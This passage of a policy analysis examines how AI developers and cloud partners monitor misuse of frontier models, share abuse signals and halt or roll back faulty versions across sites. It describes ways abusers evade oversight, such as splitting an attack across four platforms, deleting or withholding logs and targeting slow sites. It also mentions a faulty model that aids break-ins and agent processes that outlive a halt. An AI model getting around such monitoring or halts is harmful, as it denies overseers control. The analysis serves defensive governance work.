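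Anthropic justified its June rule by the need to correlate activity "across time and accounts", and OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that PSP addresses. However, a single bank may have thousands of accounts, so a system could meet both descriptions without comparing two customers. Neither company specified in its announcement whether the comparison covers more than one customer.

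The provider can use metadata to get around this in some cases. If all three stolen keys are used from the same internet address within a week, the provider can notice without opening any store, because the requests pass through its own gateway. A careful thief will change addresses, and the provider then has to compare what the requests were about. The reading software could send a numerical summary of each suspicious conversation to a central system that looks for similar ones elsewhere. As with regional logs, these summaries can reveal much of the text, so a bank that insisted on keeping its text may object.

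OpenAI can at least count the labels it receives. Three medium alerts for cyberattacks in one week could prompt it to look at the metadata of the accounts involved. But it can't tell from the labels alone whether the alerts came from one attack or three unrelated incidents.

Companies that build products on these models complicate monitoring further, because each may store text from many other businesses. Cognition, which sells programming agents, said in Anthropic's announcement that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". If Cognition's logs include a stable code for each customer, monitoring software can track a customer's requests over time without having the customer's name. Without such codes, an attacker's requests are mixed in with those of other customers.

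### When the customer is the abuser

The banks that helped design EFS worry about thieves, dishonest employees and agents that exceed their instructions. In those cases the customer wants to find the abuse. A front company set up for fraud, or a reseller that prefers not to know what its users do, would rather the abuse stayed hidden. If such a customer stores the monitoring data, it controls the rules for who can access the evidence.

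Such a customer might delete conversations before the software reads them, or keep them for too short a time. Reports on EFS differ on whether customers can choose how long to keep the data. The Stack reported that customers would store it "under their own retention policies", while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says the 30-day requirement stays in force. The difference matters for slow attacks. If an attacker takes one step every three days, 30 days of data would include ten steps, while seven days would include only two or three.

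How easily a customer can leave things out also depends on who writes the log. The customer can omit anything if its own software writes the log, but can only delete conversations afterwards if the provider's servers write them straight into the customer's store.

Two well-known techniques would make tampering harder. The large cloud companies sell write-once storage, which can block everyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a file before a set date. The provider could also keep a fingerprint of each conversation, a 32-byte code computed from the text and a random number stored with the text. The reading software would recompute the codes from the stored conversations and detect any that were missing or altered. For a customer with a million requests a day, a month of fingerprints would take up about one gigabyte, and nobody could work out the text from them. Neither company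 mentioned these measures when it announced its system.

A dishonest customer can't remove all monitoring, because the provider's real-time classifiers still check each request as it arrives and the provider has its own metadata. But if EFS sends the flag only to the customer, a fraudster learns that its pattern is visible and perhaps gets a hint about what gave it away. OpenAI's design is stronger on this point because OpenAI also receives the category and severity, and can suspend the account whatever the customer does with its copy.

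Both companies can reduce the risk by screening customers. OpenAI requires approval for ZDR, and in September Anthropic asked companies to request access to EFS. Screening works for a bank with a long public record but is less reliable for a new company whose own users are strangers. It would therefore be reasonable to offer resellers customer-held storage only with write-once protection.

### When the key or the store stops working

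A customer that manages its own encryption key can withdraw it. In a system built like Enterprise Key Management, the encrypted data keys would then be useless, and the monitor would lose access to the whole history at once. A customer might do this to hide something or because its security team suspects a break-in, and the monitor couldn't tell which from outside. Storage can also fail by accident, for example when an employee changes a permission.

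When the customer's log is unusable, the provider can keep answering without it, refuse requests until it works again, or hold the text itself for a while. A log store that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Refusing requests could add as much as 43 minutes of downtime, which a bank may find hard to accept. Answering anyway would leave that time unmonitored if the failures were all accidental, but a customer that can cause a failure can make it last as long as it wants. Holding the text would avoid both problems but break the promise of zero retention.

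A short grace period would be a sensible compromise. The provider could keep answering requests for an hour without logging them, alert the customer, and then refuse requests to the most capable models while older ones keep working. Anthropic and OpenAI did not address these failures in their announcements. A customer should specify in its contract what happens when logging fails, because this determines whether a mistake in its key service can also cut off its access to the model.

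### Who investigates a flag

Under EFS, the customer's own people investigate. Anthropic agrees that a human reviewer helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. But customers told it that the reviewer had to be one of their employees, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a US financial-sector group, worked through questions with Anthropic, including the conditions for human access.

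In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert itself and leave the investigation to the customer. EFS has since moved Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position. In Gogia's view, zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

Reviewing alerts can take a lot of staff time. If a company has a million conversations a month and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, its staff get 1,000 false alerts. Reviewing each for 15 minutes takes 250 hours a month, more than one and a half full-time jobs. A large bank's existing security team can absorb this work, but a small software company probably can't, and may start closing alerts unread.

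OpenAI, by contrast, may have to act on very little information. A firm that tests its clients' defences and a criminal gang could both receive the label "cyberattack, high", so OpenAI could suspend the firm by mistake or fail to act against the gang. To address this, OpenAI lets customers appeal and choose to share the relevant conversations. An honest firm has good reason to share them, unless its client has forbidden it to show the work to anyone.

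The provider also learns less from each case. When Anthropic's reviewers can read a confirmed attack, they can search other customers' logs for the same wording. Under EFS, the software could still search many customers' stores if the contracts allow it, but Anthropic would first have to get an example from the victim, because no one else has one.

As of early September, neither company had addressed whether a party suing the AI developer could obtain conversation logs held on a customer's servers. Under US law, the developer's duty to produce them would depend on whether it has possession, custody or control of the logs. A developer whose software reads the logs every day might have trouble arguing that it has no control over them. A court could also order the customer to produce them.

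The EU's rules on serious incidents raise the same difficulty. A developer that has signed the EU code must report the chain of events when its model contributes to a death or a major cyberattack. If a customer stores the evidence and its lawyers advise against sharing it, the developer can report the incident's category, severity and time, but not what the model was asked to do.

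## Models run by cloud partners or on disconnected sites

A developer that runs the machines serving its model still has its real-time classifiers, its metadata and the power to close the customer's account, even when the customer keeps the logs. It can lose all three when another organisation runs the machines. The table starts with the arrangement in which the developer sees the most.

| Arrangement | Example | Who runs classifiers and reads logs | Who suspends accounts | Who installs updates |
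|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service in rented data centres | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own services | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer-managed service sold through a cloud | Claude Platform on AWS | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Partner-operated deployment | OpenAI's models on Azure, Claude on Bedrock | Cloud company, sometimes with the developer | Cloud company | Cloud company |
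| Sovereign cloud | OpenAI for Germany | Probably the local operator | Probably the local operator | Probably the local operator |
| Disconnected site | Gemini on air-gapped hardware | Whoever runs the site | Whoever runs the site | Whoever runs the site, by hand |

### Services that the developer still runs

When a developer rents a data centre, monitoring changes little. The landlord supplies the processors and power, but the developer's software still checks the prompts and its staff still handle the alerts.

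The developer also keeps control when a cloud company only sells the service. In one such product, as of November 2026, AWS checks customers' logins and bills them, while Anthropic runs the models, processes the prompts and sets the rate limits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Google sells a similar "Anthropic managed" version that runs on Google's machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

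Selling through a cloud makes customers harder to recognise. An insurer that already uses Anthropic's own service and then signs up through AWS gets a second Anthropic organisation, with new keys and settings, and can send traffic through both. Anthropic asks for a name, a country and an email address at sign-up, so it can probably connect the two organisations if the insurer answers truthfully, but someone who gives false details would look like two customers.

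Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its marketplace for models on Azure. Anthropic runs the service there too, on either its own infrastructure or Microsoft's. If the customer chooses Microsoft's, prompts and responses stay on Azure, including any that Anthropic's safety systems flag for its reviewers. Classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's systems, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Anthropic can therefore compare Azure customers' scores with everyone else's, and read the text on Azure when it needs to. This split is close to ideal for cross-request detection, but in November it covered only seven of the 18 Claude models on Foundry. The Fable and Mythos models, which Anthropic considers the riskiest, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

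Some customers object to this amount of developer access. In July, InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, quoted a consultant on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, had banned Claude on Foundry. The complaint was that Anthropic processed the data and that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude. One anonymous comment is weak evidence of how banks in general behave, but Foundry did lack a European zone for Claude, and it still had only a US zone in November.

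Anthropic's own service offers only "us" and "global" routing, and so does its managed service on Google Cloud. A customer that wants Claude to run inside the EU can instead use Bedrock or Google's own Claude service. The cloud company operates the service in both cases, so choosing the EU also means choosing who monitors the traffic.

### What changed on Bedrock

Bedrock's original design kept model developers from accessing customers' traffic. AWS puts each developer's models in a separate deployment account that the developer can't enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Developers may once have received some statistics, since AWS reserved the right in 2024 to share anonymised classifier metrics with them, but its 2026 terms on abuse detection don't mention this.

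Claude Fable 5 departed from that design on 9 June 2026. To use it, customers had to turn on the provider_data_share setting, which let AWS pass their prompts and responses to Anthropic for 30-day retention and human review. AWS warned them that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". InfoQ (2026) pointed out that Bedrock had passed companies' legal and security reviews because of the old guarantee. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that AWS had gone from being a neutral broker to being a "passthrough".

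Within three months, AWS stopped requiring customers to share their text with Anthropic. *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AWS introduced a setting called aws_review when it launched Fable 5.1. Under this setting, Amazon's own staff do the human review, and the text stays with AWS. By November, the new rule also covered Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

Some customers still have the old setting switched on. It still works, and AWS treats it like the new one because AWS doesn't currently share content with any developer. But these customers have formally agreed to let AWS do more than it does today, so AWS's *Data retention* recommends that they switch to the new one.

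What AWS keeps depends on the model:

| Model on Bedrock | Text that AWS keeps for abuse detection | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Everything, for up to 30 days | By AWS |
| OpenAI's models, except four with open weights | Items that classifiers flag, for up to 30 days | None listed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | None |

(Apparent child sexual abuse material is an exception for every model. AWS may store it, review it and report it.)

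AWS describes the review in two slightly different ways. Under its abuse detection rules, reviewers may read Fable traffic that a classifier has flagged, while under its retention rules they may review any request. AWS keeps no text from Opus 4.8, even if the customer has agreed to review, so neither AWS nor Anthropic can later look for patterns in that traffic. Any history would have to come from the customer's own logs.

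The setting also applies region by region. If a bank switches on aws_review in Virginia and does nothing in Stockholm, its Fable requests to Stockholm fail. This is a safe default, because an unconfigured region can't become an unlogged route to the model. But AWS stores the text wherever the model ran, so under global routing one customer's 30-day history may be spread over several regions, and only AWS can combine it.

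Anthropic has some influence over monitoring on AWS's Bedrock platform, although it doesn't see the traffic. Its contract with AWS makes human review a condition of offering the Fable models, and AWS consults Anthropic before exempting an account from retention. Anthropic also states that its enforcement systems apply to all traffic on every platform, including Bedrock. Since AWS doesn't share the text with Anthropic, AWS presumably handles enforcement there on Anthropic's behalf.

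### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft's Foundry catalogue offers both Claude, which Anthropic operates, and GPT models, which Microsoft operates. Microsoft does all the monitoring of the GPT models, decides whether to suspend an account, and states that prompts and responses are "NOT available to OpenAI". If OpenAI bans a fraud ring from its own service, the ring can try again on Azure, where OpenAI cannot see the traffic and so cannot recognise the ring.

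Google runs the "Google managed" version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google controls data handling and rate limits and sets each model's retirement date, which can differ from Anthropic's. Google Cloud advertises this version for customers who want processing to stay within its boundary.

Developers now have a larger role in monitoring the models that Google calls Advanced AI. Under an earlier version of Google Cloud's rules, which covered no OpenAI models, only Google ran automated tools over the logs. By November the developers ran such tools too, but Google's employees still assessed flagged prompts and suspended customers. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google Cloud also requires customers to let it share their data with Anthropic. It doesn't state this requirement for versions 5.1 and 5.2, so the arrangement for those is less clear.

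In November 2026, Anthropic received Fable 5 traffic from Google, ran the model itself for Foundry customers, and received no text from Bedrock. The model and the 30-day rule were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the contracts with the cloud companies.

### Can a partner's monitoring replace the developer's?

The developer can largely guard against dangerous single requests by supplying safeguards that run wherever the model does. AWS's security testers worked with Anthropic to strengthen Fable 5's protections before the model returned to Bedrock after a withdrawal in the summer, according to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. When those safeguards detect a dangerous request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Neither company has to look at a user's history to do this.

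Finding abuse across requests is harder to hand over because each company knows different things. A cloud company knows who pays the bill and may know what else the customer does. If an account that asks a model about break-ins also rents servers that scan other people's networks, the cloud company could connect the two, while the developer would see only the questions.

Cloud companies also serve models from competing developers. When an attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against Mexican government bodies, Anthropic held half the evidence and OpenAI held the other half. If he had used current Claude Fable and GPT models on Google Cloud, Google would have had 30 days of text from both. A partner that compares the logs could therefore monitor attacks like this better than either developer. The comparison would be weaker on Bedrock, because AWS keeps only flagged items from the GPT models.

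The developer sees how its model is used on every service it runs itself. But if Anthropic wants to search Bedrock's logs for wording it found in an investigation, it has to ask AWS, which then has to understand what to look for and put the search ahead of its other work. The developer also knows more about how its model fails, so it may recognise a successful jailbreak that a cloud company's reviewer would take for an odd but harmless conversation.

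Response times may differ too. If AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the account's contact address to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't answer. This suits a company whose employee has misused a model, but an attacker with a stolen key could do a lot of damage before anyone reads the email, unless the classifiers block the requests.

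Ansari cites Heim and colleagues, who argued that cloud companies could act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for AI rules. He adds that checking the identity of a few customers who rent clusters for months is much easier than checking that of many customers whose programs send small requests all day. His ratings of monitoring tools assume that the organisation running the model cooperates. AWS and Google have good commercial reasons to cooperate, because Anthropic could refuse to supply the next model.

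A partner's monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute if the contract requires the partner to keep the text, search it for patterns the developer sends, and report what it finds. The public terms for Fable on Bedrock cover the first requirement, and the other two may be in private contracts.

### Sovereign clouds

Some governments don't want a foreign company to run the machines, so they turn to sovereign clouds, which often use software from a large American provider.

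On 24 September 2025, the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service of this kind for the country's public sector. OpenAI (2025) describes it as supported by Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, and running on Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP (2025) expected it to serve millions of public employees. In June 2026, the consultancy Sopra Steria became a partner of Delos to help public bodies move to the Delos cloud, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud* (2026).

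This arrangement adds another company between the developer and the user. If Delos takes over Microsoft's duties, Microsoft will no longer see the prompts, just as OpenAI already doesn't see them on ordinary Azure. Delos's staff would then run the classifiers, read flagged text and suspend users, and they would need OpenAI or Microsoft to tell them about new kinds of attack.

Local operation can make some attacks easier to detect. If dozens of German agencies use one service, their logs are in one place under one law, so the operator can look for an attacker who has stolen passwords from several of them. But the operator can't see whether the same attacker is also active in France or on OpenAI's own service. It could send OpenAI each alert's category and severity without the text, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does for companies. Even that might be sensitive, because an outsider who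 saw a run of alerts from one ministry could infer that the ministry was under attack.

A cloud region reserved for a government is not necessarily sovereign in this sense. AWS itself runs GovCloud, its region for US government work. When it added Fable 5.1 there in September, the model remained subject to Anthropic's rules on retention and safety review, according to AWS (2026).

### Disconnected sites

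In August 2025, Google began selling Gemini models that run in customers' own data centres, through Google Distributed Cloud. In the air-gapped version, the hardware has no connection to Google or the public internet. Intelligence agencies and armed forces are obvious customers.

Google can still train the model to refuse harmful requests and can install a safety filter before delivery. After delivery, Google receives no metadata, flags or logs, and it can't suspend a user. Every later improvement to the filter has to wait until someone carries it to the site.

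For ordinary abuse, the provider's inability to monitor use may be less serious than it sounds. A stranger with a stolen credit card can't open an account on an air-gapped machine. The users work for one organisation, which can log every prompt and keep all the records together. If the organisation is honest and has competent security staff, it can catch an employee who misuses the model at least as well as Google could remotely.

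The arrangement fails when the organisation itself misuses the model, because it can turn off the filter or ignore the log without anyone outside knowing. Ansari considered twenty ways to govern models in use and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A contract can forbid certain uses, but the developer would learn of a violation only from a leak, an inspection or the customer.

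### OpenAI's agreement with the US defence department

OpenAI gave this as a reason for refusing to supply models for disconnected devices. In late February 2026 it agreed to let the US defence department use its models on classified networks, and it published its reasons for limiting the deal to the cloud. The company had ruled out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as those in social-credit systems. OpenAI argued that in a cloud deployment it could run its own safety systems, update its classifiers and check that the department kept to these limits, with help from employees who hold security clearances. It also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow.

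Critics doubted that the cloud makes so much difference, because a drone with a network link can receive instructions from a data centre. The Atlantic reported in March that Anthropic had considered a similar cloud-only compromise in its own talks with the department and found it inadequate for this reason. The restriction does rule out weapons that need the model when they have no network link, but it doesn't rule out a model that picks targets remotely.

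Another objection is that a classifier can check the text of a request but not where the text came from. If an analyst asks a model to find connections among 10,000 phone records, the request looks the same whether the records belong to foreign soldiers or to American citizens, and whether or not a court has approved the search. OpenAI's cleared employees might be able to ask for these details, but the agreement allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, and the government has its own lawyers to say what is lawful. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording in March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

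Even so, OpenAI has more control here than Google has over an air-gapped machine, since it can change a classifier and see the effect. But secrecy rules would prevent it from freely combining the classified logs with those from its commercial service, which makes records from a classified cloud nearly as hard to compare with others as records from a disconnected site.

### An abuser with four accounts

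Suppose a criminal group divides a break-in among four accounts, each under a different name:

| Account | Who can search the text | Who can suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Fable 5 on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google and Anthropic | Google |
| A GPT model on Azure | Microsoft, for flagged items | Microsoft |

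Anthropic can compare the text of the first and third accounts, but nobody can compare all four. OpenAI sees none of the text, although one of the models is its own. The group needs no special skill to set this up, because Anthropic's documentation suggests that customers run on more than one platform and switch between them when one fails. Honest companies do this for reliability, so using several platforms isn't suspicious in itself.

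Suppose each operator has a 30% chance of catching the part that it serves, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them catches something is

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%

At least one of four separate monitors is therefore fairly likely to notice something. But each suspends only its own account, so on average 2.8 of the four stay open, and the chance that all four are caught is below 1%. If an operator that catches the group tells the others, and each of them can match the warning to its own account half the time, the average number of open accounts falls to 1.9. It would fall further with better matching, which depends on details that the group reused, such as a payment card, an internet address or the wording of a prompt.

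### Sharing signals between companies

The main body for such exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so every company in the example is a member. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. This kind of sharing suits new jailbreaks, because one company can describe a jailbreak to the others without naming a customer, and each can test its own models.

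Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also using the forum to share information about Chinese competitors that try to copy their models by collecting large numbers of answers. The copying uses many accounts on several services, so it raises the same detection problem as a break-in split up in the same way. According to Bloomberg, uncertainty about competition law limited how much the companies shared.

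These companies are rivals, so an agreement to refuse the same customers could look like a boycott under competition law. In Europe, each company also needs a legal ground under the GDPR to send or use account names and internet addresses.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose each of the four operators wrongly suspends one customer in a thousand every year. A firm that uses all four would almost never lose them all at once through separate errors. If each operator automatically copied the others' suspensions, the firm's yearly risk of losing every model would rise to about 0.4%. The risk would be higher for firms that test their clients' defences. It would be safer if an operator that received a warning investigated the account and suspended it only on evidence from its own records.

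That requires the receiving company to have records. A warning about a customer of Opus 4.8 on Bedrock would reach an operator that has metadata but no text. A disconnected site wouldn't receive the warning until somebody brought it in.

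## Halting and rolling back a model at every site

Suspending an account stops only one customer. If the model is at fault, or someone has published a way around its safeguards, the developer has to stop or replace the model at every site, and any site that misses the order will keep serving it. Most of the delay comes from noticing the problem, agreeing on a response, and carrying out the order at each site.

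### From the first sign to the last site

Suppose a developer releases a new version to ten sites, and the new version helps with break-ins that the old one refused to discuss. To undo the release, the developer has to go through six steps:

1. Detect the problem.
2. Decide between a halt, a rollback and a smaller change.
3. Send the order from the control plane to every site.
4. Stop the requests in progress, or drain them, which means refusing new requests and letting current ones finish.
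5. Load the earlier version, if the order is a rollback.
6. Confirm that every site has made the change.

Automatic monitors are good at detecting service failures, but they are probably less reliable at detecting a model's bad behaviour. In the Microsoft study by Ranganathan and colleagues, automatic alarms caught 115 of the 156 severe incidents (74%) before a customer reported them. These were reliability faults, and in 74% of them the servers returned a general error code, which a program can easily count. When a model gives a fluent, dangerous answer, the server returns the code for success, so a program that counts errors would miss it.

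Deciding whether to halt a model can take longer than detecting a problem, because a mistaken halt cuts off every honest customer. Providers can set a deadline for the decision in advance. OpenAI halts a flagged process on its research systems if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Providers can also agree beforehand on what counts as severe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each new jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a weapon and how easily others can find it. For the worst class, Anthropic commits to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

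The order to halt or roll back a model arrives almost at once, but a site that checks for new orders only once a minute may take a minute to act.

Draining a site, which means refusing new requests but letting answers in progress finish, disrupts customers less than stopping it immediately but lets more answers out. If a site receives 1,000 requests a second and an answer takes 30 seconds on average, about 30,000 answers are in progress at once. Cutting them off disrupts honest customers' work, and many customers' programs will automatically resend their requests. An agent that works for hours makes many separate requests, so refusing its next one is enough to stop the model, though programs the agent has already started on other machines may keep running.

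After a rollback, the earlier version can't use the intermediate results that the newer one cached, because they depend on the model's weights. Each site therefore has to redo the prefill for every open conversation, when it may already be short of machines. Those conversations also still contain the faulty model's answers, which can influence what the restored model writes next.

Confirming that a halt or rollback has reached every site requires a complete list of the places where the model runs. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, some customers may be able to reserve machines and keep using a model after its shutdown date. A later halt of that model would have to reach those reserved machines too. On Azure or Bedrock, the cloud company has to carry out the halt.

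### Four ways to intervene

A developer can often limit the damage before it replaces the model. The times below are rough estimates, since providers seldom publish them.

| Lever | What changes | Likely time | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account block | The gateway refuses one customer | Seconds to minutes | An innocent customer may lose service, and an abuser can open another account |
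| Classifier or prompt change | What the filter blocks, or the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | Minutes to hours, or weeks if the classifier needs training | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Traffic rerouting | Which site receives the requests | Minutes | Crowding at the other sites, and conflicts with residency contracts |
| Replacement of weights | The model itself | Ten minutes for one machine, up to a day or more for a large service | Less capacity during the change, and the loss of the new version's improvements |

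Blocking an account works against a single abuser but doesn't help with a fault that affects everyone. Rerouting traffic to other sites helps when the fault is at one site. If the fault is a bad model version, rerouting helps only while some sites still have the old version.

Rerouting also conflicts with inference residency. If Frankfurt has a fault, the developer can send most of its traffic to Virginia, but not the requests of a customer whose contract keeps inference in the EU. If the contract names a single region, taking that region out of service halts the model for that customer.

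In the Microsoft study, engineers only watched in 75 incidents, nearly half the total. They changed code or settings in 44, restarted machines in 14 and rerouted traffic in seven. In one incident they deleted a deployment, the closest any response came to halting a model. Ranganathan and colleagues class rerouting and restarts as the rapid remedies. Code changes took longest because engineers had to validate them.

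A quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025 and more than about 49 hours in May. These times suggest that a provider should not expect to improvise a halt procedure in minutes. They don't measure how fast Microsoft could stop a dangerous model, because they apparently include faults that cleared up by themselves.

### The slowest site

The number of requests that a faulty model answers after the order goes out is a sum over all the sites:

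exposed requests = r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + … + rₙtₙ

Here r is the number of requests a site receives per second, and t is the number of seconds until it stops. Suppose there are ten sites with 1,000 requests a second each. Nine stop within 2 minutes, and the tenth takes an hour:

9 × 1,000 × 120 = 1,080,000

1 × 1,000 × 3,600 = 3,600,000

The total is 4.68 million requests, 77% of them at the slow site. Halving the time at the slow site would cut the total by 1.8 million, compared with 540,000 for halving it at the other nine.

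The developer may not have to fix the slow site. If a router the developer controls stops sending requests there after 2 minutes, the total falls to 1.2 million. But an automatic router may treat the nine halted sites as broken and send their users to the slow site, the only one still running. If that site can handle 50% more traffic, it then answers 1,500 requests a second for the remaining 58 minutes, and the total rises to 6.42 million. A halt order therefore has to reach the routers as well as the machines that run the model.

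Most of the exposed requests may come before the order to halt. If the developer needs two hours to detect the fault and decide what to do, the ten sites answer 72 million requests in that time. The uneven halt adds 4.68 million, about 6% of the combined total, so a developer that detects faults slowly gains little from a faster halt.

If one in 100,000 of these requests gets a dangerous answer, 4.68 million requests produce about 47 dangerous answers. The rate may be higher at the slow site, because abusers can seek it out.

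### Keeping the earlier version on site

A rollback takes longer if a site has to fetch the old weights. Suppose they take up 2 terabytes and the site has a link of 100 gigabits a second to itself:

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits a second = 160 seconds

That is longer than the nine fast sites took to stop, even in the best case. If 50 machines at the site each fetched a copy over the same link, it would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes, so the site should fetch one copy and share it locally. The machines would still have to load the weights into GPU memory and start the engine. Jaiswal and colleagues' figure of about ten minutes, for loading from a store in the same region, is a better estimate of the total time.

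Storing an old 2-terabyte version costs only $40 a month at each site, at $0.02 per gigabyte per month, but keeping it loaded and ready to answer costs far more. A model of that size needs about four machines with eight H100s each, which cost about $108,000 a month at the reserved price quoted by Xia and colleagues. That pays for a single copy, which could serve only a small part of a busy site's traffic.

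Most sites will therefore have to reuse the machines that are running the faulty version. Suppose a site switches a tenth of them back to the old version at a time, and each round takes ten minutes. Over the 100 minutes this takes, the faulty version handles half of the traffic on average. At 1,000 requests a second, that is 3 million answers from the faulty version. If its storage can supply every machine at once, the site could instead halt, load the old version on all of them and be back in ten minutes. It would refuse 600,000 requests but give no answers from the faulty version.

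Whether to leave a faulty model running for another hour or take it offline for ten minutes depends on the fault. Customers would probably rather put up with a model that flatters them than lose service, but the short outage is clearly preferable if the model helps people attack power stations.

### Releasing a version region by region

A developer can reduce the number of sites that need a rollback by releasing a new version to one region first. If ten equal regions together serve 864 million requests a day and a fault takes a day to notice, the faulty version answers 86.4 million requests instead of all 864 million.

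The regions that still run the old version also serve as a comparison group. Suppose classifiers normally flag 1.0% of responses and the new version raises this to 1.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, the developer needs about 163,000 requests from each version. A site with 1,000 requests a second serves that many in under three minutes. Rare faults take longer. If the rate rises from one in a million to two in a million, the same calculation gives about 23.5 million requests, or six and a half hours. (Both figures are too optimistic if many of the requests come from the same customer, because those are not independent.)

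Regions differ in language, customers and time of day, so the developer should compare how much each region's measurements change rather than their levels. If the share of flagged responses rises from 1.0% to 1.3% in Frankfurt after it gets the new version, and from 1.2% to 1.4% in Virginia, which still runs the old one, only 0.1 percentage points of Frankfurt's rise look like an effect of the new version. Giving the new version to a random share of requests within each region makes the comparison cleaner, but then a fault in that version reaches every region.

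Microsoft's engineers try changes on an "inner ring" before wider release. Ranganathan and colleagues list such checks and stricter validation of settings among the remedies that led to fewer server errors during deployments.

During a staged release, several versions run at once. Under global routing, two versions may answer successive turns of one conversation, so investigators need the version number in every log entry. A rollback in the middle of a release is also easy to get wrong. If half the sites run version 6 and half still run version 5, an order to go back one version sends the second group to version 4, so the order should name the version that every site must run.

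Staging also delays protection. If a developer ships a fix for a jailbreak to one region a day, the tenth region stays vulnerable for nine days after the first gets the fix. A developer therefore needs a faster way to release urgent changes, though releasing them quickly has its own risks.

### Changes that reach every region at once

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 involved both a staged release and an instant global change. According to Google's incident report, the company had added a new check to the system that approves requests to its services. It released the code region by region from late May, but the staged release never tested the new code because it ran only when it met a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet.

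On 12 June Google added a policy with some blank fields, and its database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code crashed on the blanks, and requests failed around the world. Engineers started work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Within about 40 minutes they had used a switch to turn off the new code everywhere. Most regions then recovered, but Google's large region in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many machines restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read. The status page was also down, so Google took about an hour to post its first public notice.

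A halt order is also an instant global change. If it specifies the wrong model, or if the software that processes it has a bug, every site fails at once. A developer can lower the risk by rehearsing halts and by sending the order to one site first. In the ten-site example, waiting a minute before halting the other nine sites lets another 540,000 requests reach the model. Rehearsing affects far fewer requests, because the developer can do it on a quiet day with a model that few people use. The tools that send the order should also run on separate infrastructure, so that they still work when the service is down.

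OpenAI had a smaller outage of this kind on 9 July 2025. Its report, *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*, describes a faulty code change to a part of the control plane that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some customer traffic. One model's success rate fell for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function had many more errors than usual for about 35 minutes. Engineers fixed both problems by rolling back the code, which was quick partly because no site had to load new weights. OpenAI did not publish the share of requests that failed.

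### What OpenAI's 35-second halt covers

In November 2026 OpenAI published a much shorter time for stopping a model. Its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The figure applies only to research, although OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, also describes safeguards for use by employees and public release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system as connecting "every research inference workload", including data processing and the agents that OpenAI runs for training and evaluation.

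Customer traffic is separate, and OpenAI said that its public service has a more centralised design and that it can already take deployments offline, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report doesn't give the time this takes. If all ten sites in the example could stop within 35 seconds, the exposure would be at most 350,000 requests, but nothing OpenAI has published about Control Room supports using that figure for ChatGPT or the API.

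In the research system, a monitor that detects a problem sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, the engine checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The engine caches recent permissions, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

Control Room is also built to fail closed, so research models stop if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. Customers would find this hard to accept in a public service, because a fault in one central system would cut off every region. After the June 2025 outage, Google promised that its approval system would do the opposite and let requests through if a check fails. That is sensible for a check on usage limits, but with a halt it would let a site that had lost contact keep running a dangerous model.

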